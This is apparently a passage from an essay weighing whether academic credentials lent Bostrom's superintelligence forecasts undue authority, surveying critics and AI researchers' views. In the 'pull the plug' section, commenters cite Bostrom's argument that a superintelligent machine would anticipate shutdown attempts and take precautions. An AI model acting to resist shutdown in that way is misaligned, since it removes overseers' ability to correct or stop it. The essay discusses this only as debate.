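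On a panel after the talk, Oren Etzioni, who directed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said the talk had been blissfully free of data. The audience laughed in support, though Etzioni quickly granted that the lack of data was inherent in the problem. Thomas Dietterich, the association's president, doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion and asked what experiments could test the idea.

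Conitzer attributes the hostility to the field's history. Early AI researchers promised far too much and lost both funding and respect when their programs failed outside the laboratory. Their successors learned to avoid anything that looked like hype, and some stopped calling their work AI. Their dislike of hearing about superintelligence from their own stage is therefore understandable, but this history doesn't show whether their complaints were right.

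Bostrom got this credibility from the AI researchers who invited him, not from Oxford. His listeners were unusually well qualified to find mistakes in what he said, and Dietterich started looking for them at once. The complaint makes more sense if the researchers were worried about people who were not there. A minister who read that Bostrom had addressed a leading AI conference might suppose that the experts agreed with him.

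Etzioni's joke is a fair criticism of about half of Bostrom's case. Data could add little to the point about the chess program, but a claim about how fast machines will improve needs data, and in 2016 there was very little. Dietterich's question was better because he invited advocates to say what they would expect to see. Researchers have since begun to measure how much each increase in effort improves AI software, which is part of an answer.

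At the end of the talk another computer scientist, Moshe Vardi, compared the debate to greeting the discovery of DNA's structure by discussing only how people might abuse it. Conitzer calls this an excellent point, but thinks that if progress is hard to foresee, there will be dangers nobody has thought of as well as worries that prove unfounded. He was not neutral, since Elon Musk's donation to AI safety funded a grant he held, but he reports the critics generously.

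### The same ideas without the post

Newspapers used the title. Sandberg lists several headlines, including one about an "Oxford boffin" (British slang for a scientist) warning that AI could end the human species and another about an "Oxford prof" warning of rogue robots. The headlines show that editors expected the word "Oxford" to attract readers, but not that readers believed the stories.

People at FHI also valued the Oxford name. They considered leaving the university during the freeze but were reluctant to give up the association. In a comic poem of 2018, Bostrom wrote that at Oxford "our unusual proclivities are shielded from ridicule". He had a serious reason for wanting that protection. He told Khatchadourian that cranks had traditionally occupied the subject, and that academics had stayed away because they did not want to be confused with them.

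Measuring how much the academic title helped would require presenting the same ideas with and without it. Goertzel's review describes something close to that experiment. He found that nearly all the core ideas in *Superintelligence* had appeared earlier, or at about the same time, in the work of Yudkowsky, who never went to college. He later goes further, saying that Yudkowsky stated all the big ideas first, though he calls his own account of the book mildly oversimplified and credits Bostrom with many of the details.

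In Goertzel's account, Yudkowsky wrote for young enthusiasts who wanted to belong to an exclusive club, while Bostrom addressed sober adults. Yudkowsky's essays circulated mostly online, but Bostrom wrote a best-selling book and briefed a United Nations committee. According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, Yudkowsky's ideas entered academia with the research that he and Bostrom published together.

Goertzel was building general AI himself and disliked Bostrom's willingness to restrict such work, so he had a reason to make the book sound unoriginal. But Khatchadourian, who had no such motive, also says the book was not meant to be deeply original. He thinks Bostrom's contribution was to bring the rigor of analytic philosophy to "a messy corpus of ideas".

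Comparing Bostrom with Yudkowsky does not isolate the effect of Bostrom's academic post, because their writing also differed. Goertzel says that Yudkowsky had never produced a single document as thorough as *Superintelligence*. A publisher might have chosen Bostrom's book without considering his affiliation.

The academic form is also useful to critics, as an example used by both Yudkowsky and Chalmers shows. In the 1996 first version of an online essay, Yudkowsky used a series of ever-faster doublings that fits within four years, and he put the singularity at 2021. Chalmers used the same series in 2010 to illustrate what follows from certain assumptions, and he discussed what might make them false. The arithmetic is correct in both, but critics can do more with Chalmers's version because it identifies assumptions they can dispute.

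Thorstad could likewise dispute Bostrom's ratio of design effort to difficulty because Bostrom had written it down. If an argument gets extra attention for its academic form, it deserves some of that attention, because the form makes it easier to refute.

### Could someone just pull the plug?

Bostrom's Oxford post did not impress every philosopher. In 2016 Brian Leiter, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, linked to a computer scientist's article asking where the philosophers of AI were. He wrote in *A computer scientist wonders*, on Leiter Reports, that Bostrom's work struck him as "a bit silly", though he allowed that he might have missed something. He also asked whether people couldn't simply pull the plug.

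Chalmers replied that the issues were serious and Bostrom's work important, and he linked to his own paper on the singularity. Leiter asked him or someone else to explain why the issues were serious. Chalmers directed him to the fourth page of the paper. In an unsigned comment, someone who sounds like Leiter thanked Chalmers for an illuminating discussion of the obstacles to a singularity, and said it explained why a person might not think the concern very serious.

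Chalmers first asked Leiter to take a distinguished colleague's word for it, and Leiter reasonably refused. Chalmers then gave him an argument to read. If the comment is Leiter's, the argument did not persuade him, but it gave him better reasons for his doubts than a joke about plugs. Among people with the time and training to read the paper, the credentials question should disappear in roughly this way.

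Other readers answered the question about the plug directly. One said that people might come to depend on a machine that ran the water supply, the sewers and food delivery, so switching it off would do enormous harm. Another quoted Bostrom's reply that a superintelligent machine would expect people to try this and would take precautions. Bostrom also asked where the off switch for the internet was. Readers can see that these points are sensible, and that the one about precautions assumes the machine is already superintelligent, without knowing where Bostrom worked.

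### What a title is good for

Most people will never read Chalmers's paper. An academic title is a fair way to choose which forecasts to read, but it is a poor reason to accept one. Suppose a science minister gets two hundred letters a year predicting the end of the world and has time to read five. It makes sense for her to start with the ones from universities, because they are less likely to contain elementary mistakes. But once she has picked a letter for its letterhead, she should not count the letterhead again when she decides whether to believe it.

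The credentials argument is also incomplete, because a philosopher can earn authority about machines in other ways even if a philosophy post confers none. By 2014 Bostrom had studied AI risk for well over a decade, helped to survey AI researchers about their expectations, and discussed his drafts with technical colleagues at FHI. Critics who consider only his professorship leave out this more relevant experience.

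It is also unclear who should have had the authority instead. Forecasting the effects of superintelligence requires computer science, economics, politics and ethics, and no department teaches all of them. AI researchers had mostly left the question alone. Etzioni told Khatchadourian that he had explored such problems decades earlier, in a brief paper, and concluded that they were too remote to think about productively. If specialists don't study a question, outsiders, including some cranks, will be the first to do so.

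FHI's topics did move into AI companies and governments, and advocates sometimes reply that this vindicates the institute. Jan Leike, who had worked at FHI, helped develop the method companies use to train language models on people's ratings, and he later led safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic. FHI's program on AI governance became an independent center. In 2021 the British prime minister quoted Toby Ord, another FHI philosopher, at the United Nations.

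But many of the people who brought these ideas to companies had learned them at FHI, so their support is not independent evidence. Their careers show that the institute trained useful researchers and noticed a subject early, but not that an intelligence explosion is coming. A company can use Leike's method without expecting one.

### The critics' own credentials

If a philosophy post does not qualify Bostrom to forecast superintelligence, it does not qualify Nordmann or Thorstad to forecast that superintelligence won't arrive. Among the other critics, Carrico taught rhetoric, Pinker is a psychologist, and Deutsch is a physicist. Scaruffi, who used to manage AI engineers, comes closest to the subject, but he was never a leading researcher.

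The critics' best arguments don't depend on their credentials. Scaruffi's examples of radio stations and cars illustrate S-curves regardless of what he studied, and Thorstad needed only careful reading to see that Bostrom had treated computing capacity as if it were intelligence.

Critics lose this protection when they make their own forecasts. Readers had no more reason to defer to Scaruffi's date for a robot footballer than to Bostrom's "wild guess" about brain science.

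Critics can attack forecasts without risking a prediction of their own. An advocate might object that this is too easy on them, but academic criticism normally works this way. AI researchers could have judged Dreyfus's reasons in 1965, without waiting twenty years or asking which department he belonged to.

### When the AI scientists agreed with the philosophers

Khatchadourian wrote in 2015 that the people who saw no problem in AI tended to work in AI. That year he watched Bostrom talk to Geoffrey Hinton at a meeting of the Royal Society in London. Hinton said he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and was "in the camp that is hopeless", because governments would use it to terrorize people. When Khatchadourian asked whether anyone could control such an AI, Hinton said that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

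Hinton had shared Bostrom's worry about control all along, but by May 2023, when he left Google, he no longer believed that such machines were thirty to fifty years away. That month he and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement on human extinction, along with Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and Bengio had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks, so critics could no longer say that only people ignorant of AI feared it.

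Many critics instead alleged conflicts of interest. This accusation fits company heads much better than it fits Hinton, and it fits Bengio only a little. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory for safer AI, with about 30 million dollars from donors. So he has an organization to support, but so does almost every scientist who runs a laboratory.

Other critics say that the AI scientists are experts in the wrong subject. A person can know how to train a neural network without knowing how companies will use it, how governments will respond or how quickly an economy will change. The best-known example is Hinton's 2016 statement that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. Programs became very good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals went on hiring radiologists, who also talk to doctors, perform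 procedures and take responsibility for mistakes.

Philosophers and social scientists now object that AI researchers do not know enough about society, much as researchers objected in 2016 that Bostrom, a philosopher, did not know enough about machines. Both objections can be right, and Fisher and Severini reasonably concluded that governments should listen to more than one kind of expert.

Yann LeCun, the third winner of that Turing Award, makes the matter even harder to settle by credentials. He expects machines to surpass people eventually, but he calls the fear of extinction absurd, and in 2025 he was still arguing that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. Because the inventors of modern AI disagree, someone who wants to defer to them has to either weigh their reasons or side with the majority.

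In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Hinton and Bengio signed it, but so did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Prince Harry. The signatories were clearly not all experts, so the list is better read as a petition than as expert testimony. But the statement leaves the decision about safety to scientists and gives philosophers no special role.

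In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book became a best-seller without a professorship on the title page, which showed that a forecaster no longer needed a university to reach a large audience. Its title is a much more confident forecast than anything in *Superintelligence*. The book's success suggests that an Oxford post was not the main reason people listened to such warnings.

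Computer scientists have also argued against superintelligence forecasts. In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will spread through the economy over decades, much as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it. They are well qualified to explain what AI systems can do. But much of their argument concerns how slowly organizations change, which is a subject for historians and economists, so the complaint that an expert's credentials are in the wrong subject applies to them as much as to Hinton.

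The disagreement continued in 2026, when Altman talked of the singularity and Bareis and colleagues complained about "experts" on events that nobody has observed. By their standard, Hinton is no more an expert on superintelligence than Bostrom is. They are right that nobody has observed a superintelligence, but people can still know a good deal about the machines that might lead to one.

Outsiders may now have to rely on authority more than they did in 2014, when *Superintelligence* was published. A patient reader could check most of the book's reasoning because it depended on published facts and arguments. The best evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research is inside a few companies, whose employees can see it but have money at stake. Professors are more independent but mostly lack access. Even readers of METR's October 2026 assessment had to take part of it on trust, because Anthropic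 withheld evidence from publication.
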